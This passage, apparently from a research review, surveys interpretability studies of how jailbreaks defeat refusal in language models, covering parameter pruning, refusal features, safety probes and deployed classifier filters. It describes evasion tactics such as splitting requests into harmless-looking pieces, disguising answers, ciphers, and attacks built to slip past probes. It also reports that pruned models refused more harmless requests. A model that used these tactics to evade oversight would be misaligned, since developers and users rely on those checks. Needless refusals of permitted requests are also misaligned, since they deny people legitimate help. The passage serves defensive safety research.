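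These delayed failures may also explain the refined prompts in *HARC*. He, Wang and colleagues found that some refined prompts produced refusal words in Llama 2 7B through the last layer. If Llama 3.1 also began its replies to such prompts with a refusal, a high refusal reading before the reply would be accurate, and the jailbreak would succeed later in the reply. Researchers could check this by reading how those replies begin.

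### Shared parameters for harmful answers

Once refusal has failed, a model still has to write the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues looked for the parameters this depends on in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of the models and gave each parameter W a score:

score = W × (slope of L with respect to W)

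L is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the harmful answer, and the slope is how fast L changes as W increases. If W is 0.5 and the slope is −0.6, the score is their product, −0.3. Setting W to zero would raise L by about 0.3, making the harmful answer less likely. The researchers set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except those important for ordinary tasks.

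The researchers removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, which is about 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model. This made the replies much less harmful across a range of jailbreaks. Removing random parameters of similar size or the next-highest-ranked ones didn't have this effect. Removing parameters chosen using only malware examples also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded examples that belonged to both the training and test categories.

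The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. They also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. These extra refusals can't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, because when the researchers disabled refusal as well, the models often wrote incoherent text instead. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the models' ability to write harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge was probably still there.

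A model that keeps only the selected parameters doesn't work at all, so they aren't a self-contained module for harmful answers. Safety training may have helped separate them from the rest. In OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training, pruning could reduce harmful answers independently of refusal only after training on preferred and rejected replies had begun.

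### Many ways in and a shared last stage

Together, these studies suggest that jailbreaks might start in different ways but share a last stage, which could be the loss of refusal or the writing of the harmful answer.

The pruning results are good evidence that harmful answers depend on shared parameters. But a question about malware needs much the same answer whichever jailbreak the attacker uses, so the same parameters would probably help to write it. Removing those parameters could stop every jailbreak without showing how any jailbreak got the model to answer instead of refusing.

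Whether jailbreaks share a way of defeating refusal is harder to test, because every successful jailbreak must avoid a refusal or get an answer despite one. To share a mechanism, they must do this through the same internal change. Ball and colleagues' vectors suggest a large common component in the middle layers. The refined prompts and the replies that begin with a refusal are exceptions, because the model can still answer when the refusal signal is strong at the start.

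Models also have redundant features for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) found that these features stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. A jailbreak may therefore have to disable several features, and different techniques could disable different combinations.

Refusal can also act before the end of processing, by keeping a model from finding the answer. A November 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a model that answered multiple-choice questions wrongly when they appeared in a harmful context. A single refusal feature stopped certain attention heads from attending to the correct answer, and suppressing this feature restored accuracy to 93%.

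The evidence therefore fits partly overlapping mechanisms better than a single final step shared by all jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks weaken a similar signal before the model replies, but some succeed without doing so.

One prompt can also work on many models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transferred more often between open models whose hidden states were similar. This helps explain why models share a weakness to the same prompt, but different prompts could still exploit different weaknesses, so transfer between models doesn't show that all jailbreaks share one mechanism.

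### From small open models to deployed systems

Most of the internal evidence about jailbreaks comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and from tests in English. Larger models may represent disguised harm more clearly. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models with up to 72 billion parameters. One of their tests placed matched harmful and harmless requests inside 261 jailbreak wrappers. They defined a probe's error as 1 minus its ranking score, so guessing gives 0.5, and found that with enough training examples it followed a power law:

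E = A × N^(−α)

On the curve fitted to Qwen 2.5, the probes' error in telling true statements from false ones falls from 0.095 at 8 billion parameters to 0.059 at 72 billion. Error on the wrapped requests followed the same kind of curve, with different constants. A jailbreak that hides harm from a small model may therefore hide less of it from a large one. But these were base models, and the probes had up to a million labelled examples, so the results don't show that a safety-trained model would use the information to refuse.

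Wu and Wei also found, as Mishra and colleagues had, that wording alone often reveals which examples in a safety dataset are harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested whether probes respond to such cues by measuring how well two of them distinguished two collections of *harmless* text. The early-layer probe scored 0.87 on this task and 0.64 on distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The middle-layer probe was better at detecting harm and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of 300 prompts from an attack designed to evade detection.

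Larger probes don't always detect more jailbreaks. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), widening the probes' intermediate layer from 64 to 1,024 units raised jailbreak detection from 72% to 78% in Llama but lowered it from 64% to 56% in OLMo 3. The jailbreaks that the probes missed had moved away from the direction that separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones. A low harm reading for one jailbreak technique therefore doesn't show that the model failed to detect the harm.

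In deployed systems, a jailbreak may have to get past filters as well as the model's own refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe on the model's hidden states screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons.

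Such filters change which techniques are worth using. Against an earlier version, attackers split requests into harmless-looking pieces or made the model disguise its answers. One attack of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Attackers have little reason to lose this much accuracy unless they need the disguise to get past a filter. This may also be why the experienced attackers behind most of the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used ciphers so often. If so, ciphers are popular more because of weaknesses in filters than because of weaknesses in refusal.

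Researchers at Anthropic and Google study the hidden states of their commercial models, but their 2026 work on probes is about detecting misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that no method was best on every kind of unfamiliar data, and that adversarial attacks got past every detector more than 1% of the time. A developer could test whether the patterns in small models also occur in these systems by turning off the external filters in a test copy, running successful attacks from its bug bounty programme, and measuring the model's harm and refusal signals from the end of the prompt through the reply.
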